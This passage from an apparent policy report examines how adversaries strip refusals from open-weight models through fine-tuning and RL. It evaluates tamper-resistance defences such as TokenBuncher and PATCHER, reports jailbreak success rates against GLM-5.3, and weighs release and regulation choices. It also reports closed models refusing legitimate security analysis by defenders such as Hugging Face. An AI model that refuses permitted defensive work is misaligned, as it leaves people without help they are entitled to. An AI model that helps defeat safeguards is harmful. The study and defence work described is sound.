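The developer can reduce this problem by training the model to decline questions in the missing subject. After the same refusal training, models whose medical tokens had been replaced by a blank marker refused health questions twice as often as the unfiltered model, without refusing notably more ordinary questions. The filtered models had more trouble distinguishing one medical subject from another, such as neurology from infectious disease. A developer who filtered out both would therefore struggle to make the model treat them differently.

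Researchers who need the missing knowledge could receive it as documents. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a company hosting a filtered model could connect it to a database of sensitive papers for trusted users only. No company controls that connection for an open-weight model, but a researcher who has the papers can give them to the model directly, just as the outsider gives Model B the rulebook.

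Filtering knowledge out of a model and letting researchers supply it in documents works as a safeguard only if somebody controls access to those documents. If the papers are public, an adversary can supply them too, and the filter mostly makes extra work for both groups. If only vetted laboratories have them, researchers can restore what they need while most adversaries can't. Even then, documents don't fully replace knowledge in the weights, because a scientist who hopes the model will notice an unexpected connection between two fields doesn't know in advance which papers to give it.

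Defenders in computer security may have even more to lose. *Cyber-Capable AI Agents* (2026) describes how the hosting site Hugging Face investigated its own security incident and reported that commercial AI services had blocked its analysis of material from the incident. Its team turned to an open-weight model, GLM 5.2, running on its own machines, which also kept the data and login credentials private. An attacker and an investigator can submit the same malicious code, so a safeguard that examines only the code can't distinguish between them.

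The obstacle in that case was refusal, not filtering, and *Cyber-Capable AI Agents* cautions that the incident does not show that commercial models generally fail defenders. Still, it shows a limit to giving trusted users the documents, because Hugging Face's team already had the material it wanted to analyse and needed a model with enough knowledge of attacks to explain it.

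## Weights designed to resist further training

A developer could leave knowledge in the model, rather than filter it out for everyone, and adjust the weights so that harmful training doesn't work. Ideally, people could still use the released model and train it for harmless purposes, while someone who trained it to do harm would gain little for their money.

The protection has to be in the weights because a developer can't supervise further training of a released model or repair the model afterwards (Hossain, Kowal et al., *TamperBench*, 2026).

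An adversary wants a model that is willing to help with harm and still competent, so a defence can work by preventing either. In *A Few Steps Further*, Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues (2026) sort fifteen defences on this basis. Anchoring tries to stop the model from learning the harmful behaviour, while self-destruction lets the model learn it but ruins its general ability in the process.

### Defences against supervised fine-tuning

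The early defences were designed against supervised fine-tuning on harmful answers. Vaccine (2024) trains the model to keep refusing while small disturbances change its internal activity. RepNoise (2024) pushes the internal patterns that harmful text produces towards random noise. MLAC (2023) and the later TAR simulate a short attack during training and adjust the weights so that the attack fails. SEAM, a self-destruction method, trains the model so that learning harmful answers also makes it worse at ordinary tasks.

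Developers of such defences often reported that their models withstood thousands or tens of thousands of harmful training examples. Casper and colleagues found that when other researchers attacked the models, the best defences lasted only several hundred training steps. One step can use many examples, so these results may be closer than they look. Models with longer-lasting defences tended to lose much of their general knowledge and fluency.

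Zloczower and colleagues tested what happens when the adversary trains for longer. They applied six defences to four open-weight models with 7 to 8 billion weights, then ran the same supervised attack at three learning rates, for 72 runs in all. Every run ended with a model at least slightly more harmful than the one the developer would have released. The average increase was 0.372 on StrongREJECT, which scores answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1. One defence kept harmfulness low on one model throughout. In some other runs, harmfulness returned only as the model lost general ability, which would leave the adversary with a model of little use.

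Hossain and colleagues tested 21 models, five of them with defences, against nine kinds of tampering. They tried 40 settings for each combination of model and attack, and counted an attack only if the model kept at least 90% of its score on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU knowledge test. Every model's worst result was above 0.74 on StrongREJECT, where higher scores mean more harmful answers. The TAR defence lowered the worst result by 0.12, but the defended model scored only about 18% on MMLU-Pro before any attack, compared with 45% for the undefended one.

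A weak attack can make a defence look much better than it is. When Hossain and colleagues limited the attack to 64 steps and 2% harmful data, a carefully tuned version of a defence called Booster cut one model's harmfulness from 0.56 to 0.07. Against the full-strength attack, neither of the two defences they tuned brought any model's harmfulness below 0.82.

*Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-time Adversarial Attacks* (2026) introduces PATCHER, which prepares for longer attacks. Simulating a long attack before every training step would cost too much, so PATCHER simulates one, records the total change it makes to the weights, and reuses that change for many steps. It then minimises

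$$L = \alpha\, L_{\text{safe}}(\theta + \delta) + (1 - \alpha)\, L_{\text{safe}}(\theta)$$

Here *θ* stands for the model's weights and *δ* for the recorded change. *L*_safe measures how badly the model predicts safe answers, and *α* sets how much the attacked weights count compared with the unattacked ones.

On a model with 1.5 billion weights, PATCHER reduced the success rate of attacks on one test from 56.0% to 18.2%, its headline reduction of 67.5%. When the attack used a different collection of harmful examples, the rate on the same test fell only from 76.1% to 71.4%. The adversary chooses the examples, so this smaller reduction matters at least as much as the headline one.

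### Why uniform answers block RL

RL can also reverse refusal training, and the earlier defences did little to stop it in tests by Feng and colleagues, who designed TokenBuncher specifically to resist RL.

RL learns nothing from a group of rollouts that all receive the same score. TokenBuncher tries to exploit this by making the model's answers to harmful requests almost uniform, so that none scores better or worse than the others.

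The standard measure of variety is entropy. For the next token it is

$$H = -\sum_{v} p(v)\,\log_2 p(v)$$

where the sum covers every token *v* that the model could produce, and *p*(*v*) is the probability that it produces that one. If four tokens are equally likely, the entropy is 2 bits. If one has a probability of 97% and three others have 1% each, it is about 0.24 bits. If one token is certain, it is zero.

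Small differences in these probabilities have a large effect over a whole answer. Suppose a refusal is 100 tokens long and the model picks its usual token 99.9% of the time at each position. Four rollouts will match word for word about 67% of the time. At 99% per token, they will match less than 2% of the time. Rollouts that don't match exactly can still earn equal scores, because a grader may treat differently worded refusals alike.

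Feng and colleagues derive a limit on how strongly RL can change the model:

$$\lVert \nabla J \rVert \le C\sqrt{\bar{H}}$$

The left side is the size of the gradient, which determines how strongly RL changes the weights. *H̄* is the average entropy per token, and *C* is a constant. Because of the square root, lowering the limit to a tenth of its value requires lowering the entropy to a hundredth. The limit also gives little protection on requests where the entropy is still high.

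This weakness undermined the team's first attempt, which lowered entropy directly on a fixed set of harmful requests. After harmful RL, a 7-billion-parameter model still gave unsafe answers to 42% of the StrongREJECT requests, compared with 79% without the defence. Its answers had become uniform for requests in the set, but less so for others.

TokenBuncher therefore uses RL for the defence as well. In a short run before release, the model earns more reward for lower entropy when it answers harmful requests, and for staying closer to its original behaviour when it answers harmless questions. Feng and colleagues found that the low entropy carried over much better to new requests because the model learned from its own range of answers, including unusual ones.

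### Adding noise behind the usual answer

Even when the model almost always picks the same token, the unlikely alternatives keep their earlier order of probability. If it answers "No" nearly every time and further training makes "No" less likely, the most sensible alternative takes its place.

TokenBuncher scrambles the order of the less likely tokens. In some of its training steps, the target gives the usual token a probability of 99% and spreads the remaining 1% at random over all the others. The low entropy anchors the model to its usual answer. If an adversary pushes the model away from that answer, random tokens become more likely and the output turns into gibberish.

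The two parts conflict somewhat, because scattering probability raises the entropy that the rest of the method is meant to lower. Feng and colleagues alternate between the two parts during training and report that the defended model still refuses in normal sentences.

### Results on three small models

Feng and colleagues tested TokenBuncher on three models against four RL algorithms. The table gives the share of StrongREJECT requests that received an unsafe answer after the attack, averaged over the four algorithms. Another language model judged the answers.

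| Model | No defence | Best of four earlier defences | TokenBuncher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion weights | 75% | 65% | 0.5% |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion weights | 75% | 56% | 0.6% |
| Ministral, 8 billion weights | 84% | 75% | 1.0% |

TokenBuncher's headline result is a 52.4% reduction in harmfulness scores, compared with 2.7% for RepNoise and 10.1% for CTRAP, two earlier defences. It appears to have done even better in the detailed results, where the share of unsafe answers fell from 63% to below 1%, averaged over all the models and algorithms and both sets of test requests.

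TokenBuncher reduced scores on ordinary mathematics and knowledge tests by about 0.3%, while the four earlier defences reduced them by an average of 12 to 24 percentage points. However, Feng and colleagues used the default settings for those defences, and Hossain and colleagues found that tuning usually reduces such losses, so the comparison may overstate TokenBuncher's advantage. On a test of excessive caution, the defended models' rate of complying with harmless requests also fell by two to three percentage points.

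The smallest model learned a number puzzle and school mathematics about as well with the TokenBuncher defence as without it. When the team then applied harmful RL to these retrained models, fewer than 1% of their answers were unsafe.

### What the tests leave open

The attacks rewarded willingness to answer harmful requests rather than success at a difficult task, so they provide little evidence about whether TokenBuncher would stop RL from adding a skill. Feng and colleagues also tested harmful ability, using a reworded version of the WMDP questions. RL raised the undefended 7-billion-weight model's score from 15% to about 65%, while the defended model stayed at or below 8%. But the undefended model probably started with a low score in large part because it refused to answer, in which case most of the rise came from greater willingness.

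TokenBuncher lowers entropy only for requests that resemble the harmful ones in its training set, because lowering it for all requests would make harmless training stop working too. People could therefore still train a model to manage time and tools better, the main skills gpt-oss lacked in OpenAI's hacking tests.

Feng and colleagues assume that the adversary can pay for fine-tuning but not for continued pretraining. That may be true of a large run like Cursor's, but the training on biology papers in *Deep Ignorance* cost less than $200. Their longest RL attack lasted 500 steps, which at the speed they report for their main experiments would take less than ten chip-hours, or under $50 at $5 per chip-hour. The adversary in OpenAI's study had at least 20,000 times as much to spend. Feng and colleagues found that harmful RL had little further effect after about 80 steps, but nobody has shown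 that this holds for a much larger effort.

The models were also small. The largest, used in an additional test, had 14 billion weights, while Kimi K3 has 200 times as many. Hossain and colleagues found that models with 32 and 70 billion weights were about as easy to tamper with as smaller ones, but did not test defences at those sizes.

Feng and colleagues also tried to defeat their own defence. They made the rollouts more random, used larger groups, trained for longer, and rewarded high entropy to counteract the method directly. In each case, less than 4% of the answers were unsafe. The share rose to about 14% when the requests used in the attack differed greatly from those used in the defence. Adding some of these requests to the defence brought the share below 1%, but a developer would not normally know in advance which requests an adversary would use. In a test that combined supervised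 fine-tuning with RL, some harmfulness returned, but the model also became worse at mathematics.

These are sensible tests, but the same people designed the defence and chose the attacks. Earlier defences also looked strong until outsiders tested them. No independent team appears to have repeated the TokenBuncher results, and the benchmark by Hossain and colleagues includes neither TokenBuncher nor any attack that uses RL. Feng and colleagues warn against treating their method as a "silver bullet".

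### Accepting that refusals will disappear

Russinovich (2026), in *Fool's Gold*, instead assumes that an adversary will succeed in removing a model's refusals, and trains the model so that its hazardous answers then contain plausible mistakes. An adversary who can't tell which answers are wrong would have to check every one, and acting on a wrong answer could waste a lot of time and money.

Russinovich tested the method on eight models, using requests about chemical and biological hazards. Seven models met the criteria he had set in advance. After an attack removed their refusals, 51–90% of their answers to new hazardous requests contained at least one flaw that a judge considered fatal to the procedure. That was 27 to 84 percentage points more than in undefended models. The effect also persisted in some small experiments with RL.

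The method relies on answers being hard to check, so it would probably be less useful in computer security than in biology. Repeated sampling can also recover correct information. On one model, combining 64 answers produced a fully usable procedure for 8.3% of the requests tested, and the share was considerably higher on some other models.

Russinovich limits his claims to adversaries who lack an independent source of correct information. The defence also fails if an undefended version of the same model is public, so developers can't add it to models they have already released. The false answers may create new risks, and Russinovich says safe use would require closer control over their content. A legitimate researcher who removed the refusals would also receive the false answers.

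### What a convincing test would specify

A claim that a model "resists further training" could mean that it survived an afternoon's work by its own developers or a year's work by a rival laboratory. The three main studies each cover only part of what a reader would need to know:

| | Feng and colleagues | Zloczower and colleagues | Hossain and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amount of training | Up to 500 RL steps | Three passes through 9,000 examples | 40 settings tried for most attacks |
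| Methods | Four RL algorithms, plus a combination with supervised fine-tuning | One form of supervised fine-tuning | Nine kinds of tampering, but no RL |
| Attack data | Several sets, one very unlike the defender's | One set | Different sets for different attacks |
| Loss of ability | Measured after the defence and after some attacks | Tracked throughout each attack | Capped at 10% for an attack to count |

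The budget should include failed attempts and the time people spend on them. Casper and colleagues note that researchers measure attacks in different units, including steps, tokens, compute and effort, which makes results hard to compare. Zloczower and colleagues recommend plotting harmfulness and general ability against the amount of training, instead of reporting both at one stopping point. They also cite earlier security research that suggests doubling the length of the attack to see whether it becomes more successful. If it does, the original attack was too short to show how strong the defence is.

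The data should include requests and examples that the defender did not see, because both PATCHER and TokenBuncher became less effective when the data changed. The test should also cover supervised fine-tuning, RL and combinations of the two, and outsiders who know how the defence works should choose the attacks. Casper and colleagues list several other ways of modifying a model that researchers have not yet tested against these defences.

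A test should measure the loss of ordinary ability before and after the attack. A loss before the attack harms every user, as with TAR, while a loss afterwards can mean that the defence has worked, because the adversary ends up with a worse model. When Hossain and colleagues removed their limit on lost ability, one attack reduced a model's MMLU-Pro score from 59% to 18%. That attack would have looked more dangerous than it was if judged by its harmfulness score alone. The developer also needs to show that people can still train the model for harmless purposes.

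Researchers could use harmless tasks to test whether a defence stops RL from adding a skill. A developer could try to make a model hard to train in railway timetabling but easy to train in planning delivery routes. Outsiders would then use RL to teach timetabling to the defended model and to an undefended copy, and compare the cost of reaching the same success rate. If the defence multiplied the cost by ten, a $4,000 run would cost $40,000. That would deter some people, but not an adversary with the seven-figure budget that OpenAI assumed.

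## Who would pay for such training, and what a release decision changes

Someone who wants a capable model for a harmful purpose can use the best open-weight model as released, or wait a few months for a better one. Paying for RL makes sense only if it gives them something that neither option would.

### How far open models have come

In computer security, open-weight models improved quickly during 2026. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) measures how far they lag behind closed models by comparing the release dates of models that perform about equally well. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* gives results for GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026. On 70 short tasks that each test a particular skill, GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier. On longer simulated attacks, it matched a model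 almost seven months older. The lag was six to ten months through most of 2025.

One of the simulations is a corporate network with a 32-step attack path, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 reached about step 11 on average. In July, AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), ran Kimi K3 on the same network. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average and completed the whole attack in one of ten runs. The leading American models averaged 28.5 steps. The simulated network has no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so success there is weak evidence that a model could attack a well-guarded system.

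Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, came out in August. It refused none of the 13 attack scenarios that Irregular set it and completed three, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model. Help Net Security reports that Irregular had first seen this kind of progress in GPT-5.2, a closed model released about eight months earlier. The best closed models have since moved well ahead. The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed nine out of ten scenarios, though the tests were not identical.

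GLM-5.3 was much closer to a leading closed model at exploiting single flaws. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, by Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues at Anthropic (2026), compared it with Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had released only to selected defenders because of its hacking skills. In one test on browser software, GLM-5.3 built a complete working attack in 50 of 410 runs and Mythos Preview in 56, according to *Anthropic claims popular Chinese AI model has Mythos-class hacking abilities* in Tom's Hardware. A difference that small could easily be chance. On a harder test, GLM-5.3 succeeded in 4% of runs and Mythos Preview in 6%, while Kimi K3 never succeeded.

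NIST, the US standards agency that houses CAISI, estimated GLM-5.3's overall lag at about four months, according to The Straits Times. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* used Epoch AI's index of cyber ability and put it at six to seven. The choice of tests may explain part of the difference between these estimates, since open models seem to do relatively better on short tasks than on long ones. Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* also found Kimi K3 strong on short technical tasks. AISI cannot tell whether models stall on long attacks because they lack hacking skill or because they lose track of a long plan. Losing track of the plan was the main problem with gpt-oss.

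Anthropic sells closed models that compete with GLM-5.3, so its findings need an independent check. CAISI provides one, because it also judged GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model in cybersecurity. AISI and Irregular tested released models without training them further, and AISI thinks its results slightly underestimate what open models can do.

### The same base model, trained differently

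Z.ai's model card, *GLM-5.3*, bears directly on what an adversary could add. GLM-5.3 scored more than twice as high as GLM-5.2 on tests of exploiting software flaws. Both use the same pretrained base model, and Z.ai attributes every gain to post-training, which covers all training after pretraining, including RL.

OpenAI's few hundred hacking exercises added almost nothing to gpt-oss. Z.ai's result weakens the case that this reflects a general limit on what later training can do. The card describes the cyber ability as emergent, meaning that it grew faster than the company expected as training increased. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai also trained the model specifically in this area. The two accounts can both be true, because practice at programming and long tasks also helps with hacking.

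The comparison doesn't isolate RL, because post-training usually includes supervised fine-tuning, and imitation can teach a model things that RL alone would not. Z.ai is also a leading developer with its own training system, and few adversaries could repeat its work. But they don't need to, because Z.ai published the resulting weights.

### Training compared with waiting

GLM-5.3's weights became public about ten weeks after GLM-5.2's release. An adversary who began an RL project on GLM-5.2 in June might still have been fixing graders when GLM-5.3, a much better model, became free to download.

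A rough calculation shows when a project like this is worthwhile. Let *t* be the number of months it takes, and *m* the number of months before a free model reaches the same ability without the adversary's help. Then

$$\text{months of advantage} = m - t$$

If the project takes three months and a free model catches up in four, the adversary gets one month of advantage for a total cost of $100,000. If a free model would take a year to catch up, the adversary gets nine months at about $11,000 each. The adversary can also reuse the tasks and graders on the next model, except for tasks that are too easy for that model.

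In computer security *m* is likely to be short, because developers already train models to program and complete long tasks for commercial reasons. It could be much longer for a skill that no developer wants to teach, such as one that depends on hazardous biology. Waiting therefore weakens the case for RL most in computer security, where graders are cheapest. In biology an adversary would have more reason to train a model but would find it harder to check that the training had worked.

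An adversary can also retry failed attempts instead of paying for RL. AISI estimates that one long attempt at its simulated network, using 100 million tokens, costs $46 with GLM-5.2, compared with $85 for the closed models it matched. If a model at that price succeeded in one attempt out of ten, each success would cost $460 on average. RL that raised the success rate to one half would cut this to $92. A $40,000 training project would then pay for itself after about 109 successes, which is more than many adversaries would need. The training is worth more to an intruder whose failed attempts would alert the target.

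The $46 is what a commercial service would charge, and the service could see the requests. Tom's Hardware estimates that generating the same number of tokens with GLM-5.3 on eight rented H200s would cost $8,422 and take eleven and a half days. It concludes that few ordinary criminals could afford this. But the estimate assumes that the machine generates a single stream of 100 tokens per second, while the same chips could run many attempts at once. Many of an agent's tokens are also input, which takes far less time to process than output takes to generate. Doing the same work privately probably costs between $46 and $8,422.

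### Individuals, criminal groups, companies and states

The table gives rough judgements, based on the costs of computing and tasks, about who could train a model and who would want to. These judgements do not come from a survey.

| Actor | Money | Expertise | Reason to train instead of downloading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual | Enough for a small run on a small model | Rare | Weak, because released models already help |
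| Criminal group | Tens of thousands of dollars or more for the largest | Can hire it, at some risk of exposure | Moderate, if it repeats one operation many times |
| Company | Up to tens of millions of dollars | Common among AI and security firms | Strong, but for lawful products |
| State | Ample, at least for larger states | Has it or can buy it | Strong, if it needs secrecy or cannot wait |

An individual gains most from the work of others. When GLM-5.2 appeared, Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reported security researchers' concern that advanced hacking abilities were becoming much cheaper and easier to get. GLM-5.3-Flash, a lighter version of Z.ai's model, also linked several known flaws into one working attack for about $20 in tokens, according to Tom's Hardware. Someone with a few thousand dollars would struggle to improve on these models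 by designing their own RL tasks.

The individual has little reason to train a model to get past its refusals either. Fasano and colleagues got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64–100% of attempts, depending on the technique, while the same techniques failed against Anthropic's own models with their safeguards in place. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than the American models in its comparison.

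Criminal groups have more money, but the typical group may not need a specially trained model. Saxe argues in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency* that no single task holds back most of the criminal economy. Its members buy stolen access, payment services and attack software from one another. In Saxe's view, a private agent that helps with many tasks would change their work by letting one person supervise several intrusions at once. A good general model already offers that. RL on a narrow skill would matter more to a group that runs the same fraud or break-in thousands of times and loses money on every failure.

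Companies are the most likely to do the training, since they have the staff and can order tasks openly. Security firms, for example, have lawful reasons to teach a model to find and exploit flaws. The danger comes if a company publishes the weights, as in METR's example of a biology start-up that shares its retrained model without intending harm. Z.ai's release of GLM-5.3 resembles that case on a larger scale.

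A state with its own AI industry may have better options than someone else's released weights, including closed models from its own companies, so the weights are more useful to a state without one. Such a state could hide its interests from foreign suppliers by running the model on its own machines, and it might have a target that ordinary developers would never prepare a model for, such as an unusual industrial control system. A seven-figure project would be a small expense for most governments. States therefore have the strongest combination of means and motive, but they would also have the most reason to keep a trained model secret.

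### What is known about misuse

Most recorded misuse involves either an unmodified model or a cheap modification, such as removing the model's safeguards. Saxe points to two cases that Anthropic documented, a hacking operation and an espionage campaign, in which the attackers had an AI agent carry out much of the work. Those attackers used Anthropic's closed models, so they could not have changed the weights.

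None of these is a documented case of a criminal group or state using RL to teach released weights a harmful skill, though someone may have done so privately. Investigators can sometimes recover an attacker's software and messages, which show what a model did but seldom how someone trained it. A competent attack by a retrained model would also look much like one by a newer model.

There is also little sign so far that GLM-5.3 has caused great harm as released. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert observed that no serious attack had been publicly attributed to it by 6 October, more than a month after its weights became available (relayed in Blanco, 2026, *GLM-5.3*). He thinks this weakens the case for banning open models. It is some evidence against the most alarming predictions, but a month is a short time, and victims often have no way to find out which model an attacker used.

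### One payer and many users

Assessing each type of actor separately can give a false sense of security, because actors can pass trained weights to one another. If one of 200 organisations spends $1 million on training and publishes the result, the other 199 pay only for the download and the hardware to run it.

The number of organisations able to do the training matters for the same reason. Let *N* be that number and *q* the chance that any one of them trains the skill and publishes the weights. If they decide independently,

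$$P(\text{at least one publishes}) = 1 - (1 - q)^N$$

If 200 organisations each independently have a 1% chance of doing such training, the chance that at least one does it is about 87%. These figures are invented, but they show why a developer can't dismiss the risk just because hardly any organisations would try. As RL software improves and hosted services spread, the number of organisations able to do the training grows, even if nobody's intentions change.

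A state that publishes retrained weights gives up their secrecy, and a criminal group that does so gives up something it could sell. Either might instead sell access through a private service, which would let customers use the model but not copy it. A stranger who downloads retrained weights also has to trust a claim about them, and the person who made the claim may be wrong because they relied on a poor grader.

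Hardware also limits some users. Tom's Hardware puts the memory needed for GLM-5.3 at 306 gigabytes for the weights and about as much again for the text the model is processing. A rented server can provide that much memory, but a home computer cannot. Small retrained models would spread more easily because they need less memory.

### What openness gives defenders

The case for publishing weights is strong in computer security, because defenders use the same skills as attackers. AISI lists several benefits that apply more generally. An organisation can keep its data on its own machines, adapt the model to its work and rely on it not to change or disappear. Some safety research, including part of AISI's own, also requires access to the weights.

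Closed models sometimes refuse people with a legitimate need, as Hugging Face found when it investigated its own security incident. The newsletter piece *Open Models, Open Harnesses, Open Security* describes how Anthropic's and OpenAI's models refused security requests from the writer's team, including one to scan a program called OpenWorker. The attack on Hugging Face came from agents that OpenAI was testing, so keeping weights private did not prevent it.

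Restricted access can serve defenders too. Fasano and colleagues report that organisations with early access to Mythos Preview found more than 10,000 flaws in important software. But such a programme helps only the organisations its owner admits. According to the journalists Baptista and Chen, Z.ai argued that advanced defensive tools should also reach smaller security teams and open-source developers. An open release may be the only way for a volunteer who maintains a widely used program to get such a model.

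Defenders can also run RL on released weights, and more cheaply than an adversary can. A hospital group that wants a model to find mistakes in its own network settings can order tasks from a supplier and use a hosted service without hiding anything. Publishing weights therefore increases what both defenders and adversaries can train.

Whether defenders gain more than attackers depends on how fast they can act. Defenders must repair a flaw after finding it, and the repair protects only those who install it, while an attacker needs only one unrepaired flaw. If both sides get a strong model on the same day, well-staffed organisations may gain more than their attackers do, but a small town's water company may gain little and face better attackers.

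Developers of both open and closed models have commercial interests in this debate. *When guardrails go wrong* argues that openness makes technology safer by exposing it to scrutiny, and that companies with closed models lobby against open ones to protect their business. Lawfare cites a source close to the Trump administration who said that leading AI companies or their allies ask the administration to ban open-weight models every three to five months. These motives are a reason to check each side's evidence, but they don't settle whether a particular model is dangerous.

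### Before the weights are public

A developer can influence later training most before release, when it can still change the model or withhold the weights. The most informative step is to retrain the model as an adversary might, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss, but this takes time. Moonshot made Kimi K3 available on its own service on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. UK AISI and CAISI published their assessment on 23 July. That left at most four days before the planned release, which was hardly enough time to discuss the findings and too little to retrain the model.

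The developer then has to decide what to compare the results with. Marginal risk is the right measure for an adversary who already has something just as good, but it can hide the steady rise that Wallace and colleagues warned of. In AISI's test on the simulated network, GLM-5.2 averaged 11 of the 32 steps and Kimi K3 averaged 17. If a developer accepted any model that was no more than six steps better than the last, three further releases could reach all 32 steps without any one of them looking like a large change. An absolute limit, such as reliably completing the attack, would eventually stop the series.

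The alternatives also have to be ones that an adversary can use. A closed model with the same skill does little to justify an open release if the closed model's owner monitors requests and can ban customers. On this reasoning, GLM-5.3 probably added more risk than most releases do. It was the first open-weight model to come close to Mythos Preview in Anthropic's tests, and Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash had scored zero on the harder test.

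Z.ai did treat GLM-5.3 differently, holding back the weights for two weeks. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that selected security partners evaluated the model during that time. Baptista and Chen quote the view that this shows risk management in China becoming more sophisticated. They also describe safeguards Z.ai added, including screening requests, monitoring the model's work and training it to refuse malicious tasks. Only the refusal training is part of the weights.

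Two weeks gives defenders little extra time, adding about an eighth to the four-month lag NIST estimates. A longer delay would give them more time to repair flaws, and withholding the weights would give them until another developer published an equally capable model. That timing depends on competitors, so one company's decision to withhold may gain defenders a few months. Those months are useful in security because each repaired flaw stays repaired, but in biology a delay helps only if somebody uses it to strengthen other defences, such as checks on who can buy dangerous materials.

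### After release

Once the weights are public, the remaining controls are on people and businesses. Hosted training services can screen their customers, and sites that distribute models can remove versions trained for crime. A licence does little, because GLM-5.3's MIT licence permits almost any modification and Z.ai could enforce a stricter one only against people it could find and sue.

The law can place duties on those who modify models. Under the European Commission's July 2025 guidelines on general-purpose AI, for example, a company that modifies another developer's model counts as the provider of a new one if the modification uses more than a third of the computing that trained the original. For Kimi K2, by the earlier estimate, a third is about 10²⁴ operations. Generating 4 billion tokens of rollouts with that model and training on them takes about 10²¹, a thousandth of the threshold.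 Cursor did about three times as much computing on Composer 2 as its base model had required, which would put it far above the threshold.

A duty based on the amount of computing used therefore applies to the largest modifiers and misses a small training run on dangerous tasks. Basing the duty on tested ability instead would cover METR's biology start-up, whose run might be small but whose published weights could be hazardous. The start-up would then have to pay for a proper test, and a regulator would have to decide which test results made a model too dangerous to publish. Neither rule would stop a criminal group from training in private, but a company that has to test its retrained model before publishing it is less likely to release weights that spare such a group the expensive part of the work.
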